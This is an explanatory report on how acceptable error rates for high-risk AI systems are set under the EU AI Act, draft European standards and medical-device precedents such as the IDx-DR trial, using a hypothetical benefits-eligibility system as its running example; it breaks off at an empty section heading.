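# Setting Acceptable Error Rates for Certifying AI Systems

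## What the law asks for and who has to supply the number

An acceptable error rate is the largest share of wrong outputs that an AI system may produce and still be sold or put into official use. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires AI systems in sensitive fields to be accurate enough for their purpose, but it sets no maximum error rate. Somebody has to choose the rate, defend it, and show by testing that the system stays within it. Medical device regulators and carmakers have done comparable work for years, and their methods are the main precedents.

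A hypothetical software company builds a system that reads applications for a public benefit and recommends whether the authority should grant or refuse each one. The system will sometimes recommend refusing people who qualify and accepting people who do not. The Act gives no percentage for a lawful error rate, and Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or case law that clarifies the point.

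The duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is either a product, or the safety component of a product, for which the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act already require an outside assessment, or if its use appears in Annex III, which covers education, law enforcement and public services, including eligibility for benefits. An Annex III system is exempt if it does only minor preparatory work, but the exemption never covers a system that profiles people (Article 6, in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*). The benefit system is therefore high-risk, because evaluating an applicant's income and household is almost certainly profiling.

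### The duties in the Act

Article 15(1) requires a high-risk system to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle (AGORA's archive copy of the original *EU AI Act*, 2024). Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, such as a badly scanned payslip. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", according to *Recital 74* in the preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) explains that state of the art means established good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. The required level can therefore rise as practice improves, and an error rate that matches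 good practice in 2028 may be too high a few years later.

Article 9(8) makes this general duty more concrete and easier to test. Before release, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a number. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A metric is the quantity to measure, such as the share of entitled applicants whom the system would refuse, and the threshold is the value it must not exceed. Because both must be "prior defined", the provider cannot run the test first and then declare the result good enough. The Act does not define "probabilistic", but the word most naturally means a limit on the error rate rather than a guarantee of no errors.

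Article 9 also requires the provider to reduce residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures, to an acceptable level. Since the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, counting errors is not enough to set the limit. A wrongful refusal that an official corrects within a day is less severe than one that makes a family lose its home, so an error rate that is tolerable in one scheme could be indefensible in another.

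Article 15(3) also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, which go to the deployer, the organisation using the system (here, the benefits authority). Under Article 13(3), the instructions must also describe any known circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. Supervisory authorities and outside assessors get a fuller file, the technical documentation. According to the European Union's *Annex IV* (2024), it must contain the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, together with test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. It must also state the overall expected accuracy and, as the European Commission's *Annex 4* shows, the accuracy for particular persons or groups on whom the authority will use the system. For the benefit system, that could mean separate error rates for pensioners,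 single parents or recent immigrants. The deployer has a weaker claim to the group figures, because the instructions for use need to include them only "when appropriate".

Annex IV also requires the provider to justify its metrics, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out. It does not explicitly require the provider to justify the limit. A provider could explain at length why it measured wrongful refusals and write very little about why a 3 per cent rate is tolerable. The risk management account in the same file should include that reasoning, but the Act does not prescribe its form.

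Article 15(2) directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, in cooperation with metrology authorities, the public institutes responsible for reliable measurement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider it uncertain whether anyone is developing such benchmarks. A good benchmark would let an authority compare two suppliers' refusal rates on equal terms, but it would not settle whether the better rate was good enough.

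### What "accuracy" means and how to count errors

In statistics, accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. The Act uses the word more broadly. In its request for standards, the European Commission defines accuracy as the capability of the system to perform its task, and adds that "statistical accuracy" is only one of several possible metrics. This definition is addressed to the writers of standards, so a court could in principle read Article 15 differently, but it fits the Act's own definition of performance as the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose.

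The clarification followed a complaint in early 2022 from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) that the draft Act relied on accuracy, a metric that can make a dangerous system look good. Davenport, in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, gives the example of a cancer that occurs in 1 per cent of cases. A test that always answers "no cancer" is wrong 1 per cent of the time. It therefore scores as more accurate than a test that finds every cancer but raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of healthy cases, which has an overall error rate of 1.98 per cent.

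A table of counts avoids this problem by showing the two kinds of error separately. Suppose the provider tests the benefit system on 1,000 past applications for which experienced caseworkers have established the right answer. "Positive" means the applicant is entitled to the benefit.

| | System recommends granting | System recommends refusing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant is entitled | 570 true positives | 30 false negatives | 600 |
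| Applicant is not entitled | 40 false positives | 360 true negatives | 400 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- The false negative rate is the share of entitled applicants whom the system would refuse: 30/600, or 5 per cent.
- Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of entitled applicants whom it finds: 570/600, or 95 per cent.
- The false positive rate is the share of applicants without entitlement to whom it would grant the benefit: 40/400, or 10 per cent.
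- Specificity is the share of applicants without entitlement whom it correctly refuses: 360/400, or 90 per cent.

Sensitivity and the false negative rate add to 100 per cent, as do specificity and the false positive rate, so a limit on one rate in a pair also sets a limit on the other.

Statistical accuracy in this test is 930/1,000, or 93 per cent. A rival system that made 70 errors, all of them refusals of entitled people, would also be 93 per cent accurate, but its false negative rate would be 11.7 per cent and all the harm from its mistakes would fall on applicants. Composite scores have a similar weakness. The F1 score, for example, combines sensitivity with precision (the share of positive recommendations that are right), so a reader cannot tell from it which kind of error the system made. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call decisions such as the choice of metric "techno-normative"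 because they look technical but settle which errors, and so whose losses, count for more.

The share of refusals that are wrong also depends on how many applicants are entitled. In the table, the system recommends 390 refusals and 30 of them are wrong, about 7.7 per cent. If only 200 of 1,000 applicants were entitled and the false negative and false positive rates stayed the same, the system would recommend 730 refusals, of which 10 would be wrong, or 1.4 per cent. A figure for "wrong refusals" therefore means little until the provider states what it is a share of and which population it describes.

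### Error limit and decision threshold

In this field, "threshold" can mean either a decision threshold or an error limit, and confusing the two leads to mistakes. Many systems of this kind give each application a score, say between 0 and 1, and recommend granting the benefit when the score reaches a set value, called the decision threshold. An error limit is the highest true error rate that the provider's pass rule allows. A decision threshold of 0.5 does not mean that half the recommendations may be wrong.

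Suppose the table above came from a decision threshold of 0.5, and the provider has set a limit of 3 per cent on false negatives. The system's rate is 5 per cent, which is over the limit. The provider lowers the threshold to 0.4, so the system recommends granting more applications. Wrongful refusals fall from 30 to 12, or 2 per cent, while wrongful grants rise from 40 to 80, or 20 per cent. The system now appears to meet the limit, although it is no better at telling entitled applicants from others. Even a system that recommends granting every application would meet it, with a false negative rate of zero.

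A limit on one kind of error has to come with a limit on the other, or at least a reason for leaving it out. The provider also has to fix the decision threshold before the final test, because moving it afterward changes both error rates, and the test results no longer apply to the system in use.

In Article 9(8), "probabilistic thresholds" must mean error limits, because the provider tests the system against them, and a decision threshold is part of the system being tested. The two are easy to confuse because a decision threshold is often a cut-off on a predicted probability.

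An error limit is one part of an acceptance criterion, the complete pass rule that the provider sets before testing. The other parts are the metric, the population and the confidence level. For the benefit system, half of the rule might be that the system recommends refusal for no more than 3 per cent of entitled applicants to the scheme, shown with 95 per cent confidence. The rule needs a confidence level because a sample of past cases gives only an estimate of the true error rate.

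### Who fixes the limit

The AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general approach to product law. Legislation under this framework contains only "essential requirements", which describe the result to achieve and leave the technical means open. Harmonised standards supply the technical detail, and for the AI Act two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. Using the standards is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal has cited one, it carries a "presumption of conformity", meaning the law assumes that a system meeting the standard also meets the matching legal requirement. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to those requirements, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and the presumption covers only what the clauses cover. If a standard on accuracy prescribes a procedure for choosing a limit,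 a provider that follows it may still have to pick the figure.

There is some reason to expect the standards to prescribe a procedure rather than a number. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* describes harmonised standards as legal acts whose scope should remain technical, outside political judgement, and how many people in need a state may wrongly turn away is hardly a technical question. The European Commission's request also asks for standards that require providers themselves to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" accuracy metrics and levels, though it allows standards that measure particular kinds of system against defined levels "where justified". The accuracy standard is still a draft. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records only one published standard for high-risk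 systems, on quality management. Where standards are missing, Article 17 requires the provider to set down its own means of meeting the requirements.

The next step is conformity assessment, which demonstrates that a system fulfils the requirements. Who carries it out and what "certification" means both depend on the kind of system. For the benefit system, the provider does the assessment itself. It compiles the technical documentation, draws up an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. No outsider has to look at the error limit before the authority starts using the system, and the marking shows only that the provider vouches for it. The Act's definitions reserve the word "certification" for third parties.

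Those third parties are chiefly notified bodies, independent organisations that a state designates to assess products before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, lists the types of system for which states can designate notified bodies, and biometric systems are the only Annex III use on the list. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, instead goes through the assessment that the law for that product prescribes, with the AI Act's requirements as part of it. Where that law requires a notified body, certification has its ordinary meaning, that an outside expert has examined the evidence and issued a certificate.

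Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer of a product containing high-risk AI may do this only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, also cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. The accuracy standard is still a draft and no substitute exists, so these manufacturers cannot yet skip the notified body. But the notified body normally judges an error limit that the provider has proposed. It can find the figure or the evidence inadequate, but the Act gives it no table of permitted error rates.

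After release, national market surveillance authorities check compliance, and fines can reach 15 million euros, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. If the provider built the benefit system on its own general-purpose model, such as a large language model, the Commission's AI Office supervises it instead. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could narrow the range of defensible limits. Until it does, an inspector or a judge may well be the first outsider to ask whether 3 per cent was appropriate, after the system has refused people.

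### When the duties apply

The European Union's 2026 amending regulation, dated 8 July and in force since 27 July, also postponed the high-risk requirements. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. For some of those products, including cars, aircraft and now machinery, the requirements take effect mainly through the sector's own legislation. The regulation's preamble cites the late standards as one reason for the postponement.

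High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the new rules unless their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. An authority that puts the benefit system into service in the summer of 2027 and does not change its design therefore has until August 2030 to comply. If the provider first supplies the system in January 2028, it must already have set its metrics and limits, tested the system against them and declared the resulting accuracy.

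## What the draft European standards require and what they leave open

CEN and CENELEC have finished one AI Act standard, on quality management, and it does not set an acceptable error rate. Their draft standard on risk management requires providers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The accuracy standard, where readers would expect to find a figure, only became a new project in August 2026.

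### What the Commission asked for

CEN and CENELEC are working from a request, C(2025) 3871, that the European Commission issued in June 2025. It replaced a 2023 request that predated the final text of the Act and on which the two organisations had reported significant delays. The Commission wanted standards on ten subjects by 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after it signed the decision, and the first standard came out more than ten months after that deadline.

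Accuracy and robustness are separate items on the list, although Article 15 covers both. The Commission wants specifications "ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy", but also wants providers to select and declare their own metrics and levels. These aims are in some tension, because a standard that leaves the level to the provider can ensure an appropriate result only if it constrains how the provider chooses it. The Commission ties the accuracy standard specifically to Article 15(3), the duty to declare accuracy in the instructions for use, so it may have expected rules for choosing and reporting a level more than a prescribed level.

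The Commission's request has only one substantive sentence on robustness, which calls for full coverage of Article 15(4). Besides resilience, that paragraph requires providers to control feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. The benefit system would have such a loop if its provider kept retraining it on decisions that officials made by following its recommendations. The request allows defined levels of accuracy for particular kinds of system "where justified", but includes no such provision for robustness. International drafts such as ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 may supply test methods, but harmonised standards can build on international ones only where these are compatible with the Act.

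All the standards must contain, "where applicable", testing procedures and objectively verifiable criteria. A pass rule that the provider wrote could satisfy this condition if an inspector can check whether the system passed.

The standards are "horizontal", meaning they apply across sectors. The Commission accepts that their drafters cannot always consider each intended purpose, and asks them to offer a range of technical solutions for manufacturers to choose from. It also permits "vertical specifications" for particular sectors, and separately mentions specifications for biometric systems. CEN and CENELEC may therefore set an accuracy level for benefit systems if they can justify one, but they have no clear duty to do so.

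The annex that maps each standard to the Act must also identify any relevant requirements the standard does not cover. If the accuracy standard leaves the provider to set the limit, the annex should show whether the presumption of conformity covers that limit or only the way the provider chose it.

### Risk criteria without risk levels

prEN 18228 covers acceptable error more fully than the other draft European standards. CEN and CENELEC sent it to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The scope clause of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The public sample of the draft stops partway through the definitions and gives only the headings of the later clauses and annexes, so any account of their content based on the sample is inferred from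 those headings.

Those headings still indicate much of the intended procedure. Clause 4.2 makes management responsible for the policy for establishing the criteria, so the choice is not left to engineers alone. Clause 4.4 covers the criteria themselves in about four pages. Clause 8 covers testing, and clauses 9 and 10 cover evaluating the remaining risk. This order is consistent with the Act's requirement that providers define metrics and thresholds before testing.

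Clause 4.4 has one process for residual risk and another for "overall residual risk". In product safety, the first normally means judging each remaining risk separately and the second means judging them all together. Suppose bad scans, outdated income records and mistranslated letters each lead the benefit system to recommend refusing 1.2 per cent of entitled applicants. The provider might find each risk tolerable, but if the errors affect different people, the combined rate is 3.6 per cent, above the 3 per cent limit in the running example. An overall judgement would also have to consider other harms, such as long delays or worse treatment of one group.

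The error rate that a risk criterion allows depends on what happens after an error. Suppose the provider decides that the system may cause at most 1 in 100 entitled applicants to lose a month's payment. If officials catch two out of three wrongful recommendations in time, a false negative rate of 3 per cent just meets the criterion. If they catch only one in three, the rate has to be 1.5 per cent or lower. The scope clause lets the provider choose the 1 in 100 figure, so the error limit depends on the provider's choice.

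The word "objective" might restrain a lenient provider. The draft defines objective evidence as data supporting the existence or truth of something, which can come from observation, measurement or testing. An objective criterion is therefore probably one that somebody else can check against evidence. It can involve value judgements, and it may not be a number, since a note to the definitions allows qualitative findings about performance. The "probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9(8) would still call for figures where a provider can measure error rates. Annex D, about a page long, concerns objective evidence for establishing the criteria. For the benefit system, useful evidence might include how often caseworkers wrongly refuse people today and how often appeals succeed.

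Annex C.3 covers criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, which are probably the hardest to set. The draft is based on product safety and takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971, the medical device standard. Physical injuries can be ranked by severity, but there is no agreed scale for discrimination or the loss of a fair hearing. EU law permits limits on many rights only where they are necessary and proportionate, and a few rights admit no limits at all. A provider may therefore need a flat prohibition alongside its error rate, such as a rule that the system must never treat an applicant's ethnic origin as a reason for refusal. Annexes C and D are both "informative", which means they contain guidance, not requirements.

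The draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and its drafters did not intend it for risks to organisations. A provider therefore cannot use it to defend a 3 per cent error limit by showing that it could afford the compensation claims at that rate.

### The finished standard and the missing ones

The finished standard, EN 18286:2026, specifies how organizations that provide AI systems in any sector should define, implement and maintain a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A quality management system is the set of procedures and responsibilities through which a company controls its own work. Article 17 of the Act requires one, including procedures for testing before, during and after development. According to the European Commission, the existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, is not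 sufficient because its goals and definitions do not match those of the Act.

According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The citation shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts a provider's compliance on a point the standard covers must now prove non-compliance.

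EN 18286 helps with error limits only indirectly. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which reports the views of the consumer body ANEC, describes the standard as turning legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify. A provider with such processes should be able to show who approved the 3 per cent limit, when, and on what evidence, but it could show the same for a limit of 10 per cent. Good records do not show that a limit is acceptable, and the presumption of conformity attached to EN 18286 does not make a system accurate enough under Article 15.

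As late as December 2025, the plan was for a single document, prEN 18229-2, to cover both accuracy and robustness. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), named it in a guide for providers as the future basis for evaluating both. The planned document has since been split. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the catalogue of an EU-funded standards initiative, lists transparency as Part 2, accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. The changes seem to have affected the whole series, because the risk management draft of May 2026 still refers to a Part 1 that combines logging, transparency and human oversight.

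Both new parts date formally from 4 August 2026. DIN, the German standards body, gives that date in its project record for Part 4, *AI trustworthiness framework*, which covers accuracy, and in a matching record for robustness. The same European working group is responsible for both parts. The drafters may well be reusing text from the combined document rather than starting from scratch. DIN's records give neither a drafting stage nor a target publication date.

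The timetable is still tight. The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If it takes as long again, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the accuracy standard by about the end of August 2027 for it to carry a presumption of conformity when the duties for Annex III systems begin that December. Providers would then have three months to read it, choose metrics, collect test cases and run the tests, unless they had worked from drafts. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it, as it did in 2025.

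The accuracy standard, when published, will probably not contain a limit for benefit decisions. StandICT.eu says Part 4 offers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the accuracy of AI systems and is "not specific to any particular sector". An annex could still set levels for certain systems, as the Commission's request allows, but the general clauses can hardly set one figure for exam marking, border control and child benefit.

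### What providers can do in the meantime

AESIA's accuracy guide is one of the few official documents that providers can already use, though it is not binding, even in Spain. The agency wrote it as part of Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out compliance under official supervision, and last revised it on 10 December 2025. AESIA covers robustness in a separate guide.

AESIA mainly advises that a system must meet minimum levels of accuracy, or task-specific metrics, that the provider has set in advance. The provider chooses the metrics and their values to suit the intended purpose, and must then keep the system at those levels throughout its life. The technical documentation should record the levels, thresholds and metrics, and how to interpret them. AESIA also expects providers to check their reasons for choosing those metrics and to monitor both the state of the art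 and the law.

The guide treats choosing a target function as part of the same work. A target function is the quantity that training optimizes, and it can differ from the metric in the acceptance criterion. If the provider trains the benefit system to make as few errors as possible overall, the system may refuse many entitled people to avoid a larger number of wrongful grants. A provider that has set a limit on wrongful refusals needs to account for it during training rather than discover the conflict in the final test.

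AESIA's term "thresholds" could cover both the error limit and the decision threshold, so a careful provider would document both. AESIA's approach is essentially the same as that of prEN 18228, in which the provider sets a minimum, justifies it and keeps to it. A company that followed the guide would have much better documentation than one that waited for the standard, but it would still have no official view on whether 3 per cent was low enough.

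### Whether the standards should contain numbers

The first argument for leaving numerical limits out of the standards is that AI systems have such varied uses. A false alarm from a system that flags exam cheating has almost nothing in common with a missed alarm from a safety component in a lift. Even among benefits decisions, wrongly refusing someone emergency housing support does more damage than delaying a small heating allowance by a week. A single limit would have to be either loose enough for the least serious use or so strict that it excluded useful systems elsewhere.

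How many wrongful refusals are tolerable also depends on how a society weighs the interests of claimants against those of taxpayers, and committees of technical experts have no obvious mandate to decide that. A percentage in a standard could make a political choice look like a technical one. It could also become outdated, because the Act measures accuracy against the state of the art, which advances during the years it takes to revise a standard.

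Those who want numerical limits can reply that when the standard sets none, the provider makes the value judgement instead. A stricter limit means longer development and lost sales for the provider, but it is applicants who may be unable to pay their rent when the system is wrong. Two companies could both follow prEN 18228 fully and set limits of 3 and 8 per cent for the same benefit. Among 100,000 entitled applicants, those limits would allow 3,000 and 8,000 wrongful recommendations respectively. No outsider would have to review either figure before release. If the accuracy standard gave a presumption of conformity to any provider that had followed the procedure, an authority would have to prove that a provider's chosen limit was wrong without an official figure to compare it with.

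High-risk systems vary too much for a single error limit to suit them all. This objection is much weaker against a limit for one narrow use, such as deciding eligibility for a particular benefit, where the errors, the people affected and the existing human performance are all reasonably well known. The Commission's "where justified" clause leaves room for such limits, but they would need a common test set or at least a common description of the population. Otherwise, a provider could comply by choosing easy cases. For example, a 3 per cent limit is easy to meet on tidy applications from people with one employer but much harder to meet on applications from people with irregular work.

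A standard could also restrict the provider's choice of limit without setting the limit itself. It could require the provider to compare the system with the caseworkers it assists, consult people who claim the benefit, publish the reasons for the limit, and use a stated confidence level in the test. These rules would not stop a determined provider from choosing a lenient limit, but they would make the choice visible and give a supervisor specific grounds to challenge it. Clause 4.4 of prEN 18228 may contain such rules. If it requires only a documented process, the criticism that each provider sets its own limit is largely correct.

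More specific standards may follow for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council (2026), the law that postponed the high-risk duties, also added a paragraph to Article 40. The Commission must now ask for standards that help manufacturers meet the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I together. A joint standard for medical devices, for example, would cover a much narrower range of uses than Part 4 does. The new paragraph does not cover the benefit system, which falls under Annex III.

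### Who writes the rules

The objection that experts lack a mandate to set error limits is partly an objection to how European standards are made. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, brings together experts from industry, society and academia. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-governmental organisation that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman's summary when opening the inquiry, the organisation alleged that the Commission had not required the publication of JTC 21's membership or the interests its members represent, that minutes and working documents were not public, and that big technology companies predominated on the committee.

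The European Commission replied that it reviews each finished standard before citing it. Its representatives also attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and counsellors, but they do not draft. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho (2026), asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness during drafting, and how it would handle public requests for documents.

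Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

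The decision clears the Commission's conduct but does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private standards bodies. The Commission's review also comes late for anyone who wants to influence an error limit, because the committee has already settled the text. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, but that ruling is of limited help with drafts. A claimants' association that wanted to comment on prEN 18228 could see from the public sample that the draft has a clause on risk acceptability, but not what the clause requires.

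If the standards do not arrive or prove inadequate, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", which are binding legal acts that set out technical means of meeting the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The 2026 amendments left this article unchanged. The Commission can use it only if it has requested a harmonised standard and the standards bodies refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered a standard that did not match the request or did not sufficiently address fundamental rights. In addition, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect one to be published within a reasonable period.

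CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline for an accuracy standard. The citation of EN 18286 is no obstacle either, because that standard covers quality management under Article 17. It remains open whether a cited accuracy standard can still be expected within a reasonable period. The Commission can plausibly say that it can, because Part 4 is registered as an active project, but that position will be harder to maintain if no draft is out for comment by mid-2027.

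Common specifications would partly answer the objection about mandate. A committee of member state representatives votes on them, so elected governments would share responsibility for any figure. The EU already uses common specifications to set numerical performance requirements for some diagnostic tests. A provider that departs from a common specification also has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, whereas it may ignore a harmonised standard without explanation. If the Commission set a 3 per cent limit for wrongful refusals, a company that preferred 8 per cent would have to explain how its system protected applicants equally well. The Commission would have to repeal the specification, or the overlapping parts of it, once it cited a harmonised standard covering the same requirements.

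## How medical device regulators set performance thresholds

Medical device regulators have long used a risk standard that sets no acceptable error rate. Manufacturers and regulators instead settle specific sensitivity and specificity figures for each AI device that reaches the market. The manufacturer either commits to a performance goal before its trial or shows that its device is no worse than current practice, within a stated margin.

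### ISO 14971 and the manufacturer's own criteria

The scope clause of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, requires manufacturers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify levels. AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the American edition, reproduces the clause unchanged. The draft AI standard prEN 18228 takes the same approach in almost the same words, so device makers' experience is a fair guide to what AI providers will face.

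Van Vroonhoven (2022) explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* that a manufacturer's top management first writes a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk. The policy must reflect regulations, international standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders. The criteria for a particular device then go into its risk management plan. Writing them down early makes it harder to adjust them later to fit disappointing results.

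The manufacturer next identifies the situations in which the device could cause harm, and estimates how severe and how likely the harm is in each. It may split the probability into two factors, P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the chance that the hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the chance that it leads to harm. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients screened by a hypothetical software product have an eye disease, and the software misses the disease in 10 per cent of them. P1 is then 2 per cent. If 5 per cent of the missed patients lose some sight before their next check, P2 is 5 per cent and P is 1 in 1,000 patients screened. Halving the miss rate would halve the risk, but so would a follow-up scheme that halved P2. The manufacturer therefore has to estimate how common the disease is and what happens to the patients the software misses before it can turn a risk criterion into an error limit.

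Many manufacturers plot these estimates on a chart. Van Vroonhoven's example has five levels of probability, from "improbable" to "frequent", and four of severity, from "minor" to "fatal". Some combinations count as negligible and some as unacceptable. For those in between, the manufacturer should look for ways to reduce the risk further. The levels are only examples, and a chart alone is not a set of criteria.

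If a risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer must try to reduce it, preferably through safer design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and finally through warnings and training. When no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh the device's benefits against the remaining risk. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must modify the device, restrict its intended use or abandon it. The manufacturer must also weigh all the remaining risks combined against the benefits. Under this process, the same miss rate could be acceptable in a clinic where patients would otherwise get no screening but unacceptable in a hospital with specialists on site.

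### The European duty to reduce risk as far as possible

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, also requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as reducing them without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. A manufacturer may therefore have to keep reducing risk after it reaches its own fixed acceptance level. Suppose the eye-screening company accepts missing 10 per cent of cases and its software misses 8 per cent. If better training data would cut that to 5 per cent with no loss elsewhere, the company should still make the improvement.

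A guest column in Outsourced Pharma (2020) concluded that risk charts may not be useful under this approach, because the manufacturer has to reduce each risk as far as possible whether or not it falls in an acceptable zone. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, manufacturers also cannot let economic considerations limit how far they reduce a risk. Van Vroonhoven finds no conflict between the standard and the regulation, since the criteria for acceptable risk can include the duty to reduce risk as far as possible and can use a technical standard or a legal limit to define where reduction ends.

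That solution works well for electrical insulation, where a standard can describe a proven design. It is harder to apply to diagnostic software, because a manufacturer can nearly always miss fewer cases by accepting more false alarms. It makes sense to stop when reducing one error further would do more harm by increasing the other, and finding that point again requires a judgement about benefit and risk. Article 9 of the AI Act similarly requires providers both to reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design and to bring residual risk to an acceptable level. The provider of the benefit system may therefore have to reduce risks further even after it meets its 3 per cent limit.

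### A goal agreed before the trial: IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that detects the disease in photographs from a primary care clinic without a clinician interpreting them. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. Because there was no earlier device to compare it with, IDx-DR went through the FDA's De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

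IDx funded the trial of its software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, and the FDA had input on the endpoints, statistical tests and design. A contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the company away from the software and the results until the data were final. In 2017, ten clinics enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff with four hours' training took the photographs for the software. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images and scans of the same eyes, which experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded without seeing the software's output.

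The researchers could compare the two results for 819 participants. Of the 198 with more than mild disease, the software found 173 and missed 25. Of the other 621, it cleared 556 and wrongly flagged 65. The main results, which come from a statistical model and differ slightly from these raw shares, were as follows:

| | Value the trial had to rule out | Performance goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
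|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, calls 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity the performance thresholds, but the trial could succeed without proving either figure. Its statistical plan required it to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent, with a 2.5 per cent chance of a false pass on each. The limit on missed disease was therefore 25 per cent, rather than the 15 per cent implied by the stated threshold.

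The confidence interval for specificity lies above the goal. The interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8 per cent, so the trial did not show with the same confidence that true sensitivity was at least 85 per cent. Finding about 162 of the 198 cases, or 82 per cent, would have been enough to rule out a true sensitivity of 75 per cent. The trial would then have succeeded under its statistical plan, although the FDA might still have refused a device that fell short of its stated goal.

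A trial uses two figures, the device's assumed sensitivity and a lower one that the trial must rule out, because a device whose true sensitivity was exactly 85 per cent would nearly always fail a test that had to rule out everything below 85 per cent. A wide gap between the figures also keeps the trial small. Assuming a true sensitivity of 85 per cent, IDx needed 149 people with the disease to have an 85 per cent chance of ruling out a sensitivity of 75 per cent. By the same calculation, it would have needed about 530 to rule out 80 per cent.

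Abràmoff and colleagues and the FDA's summary explain the goals only briefly, as reflecting "anticipated enrollment numbers" and regulatory requirements, so the number of patients IDx expected to recruit influenced the figures. The documents give fuller reasons for accepting the device's performance. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly detected on average only 33, 34 or 73 per cent of cases by the same grading standard, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. The FDA reasoned that a missed case is less dangerous because the disease progresses slowly and later screenings can find it, and that a false alarm leads only to an examination patients should have every year anyway.

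These arguments strongly support allowing an imperfect test, but they would support a goal of 80 or 90 per cent about as well as one of 85. IDx at least had to discuss its goals with a regulator, while the provider of the benefit system can set its limit without consulting one.

### Reference labels and enriched samples

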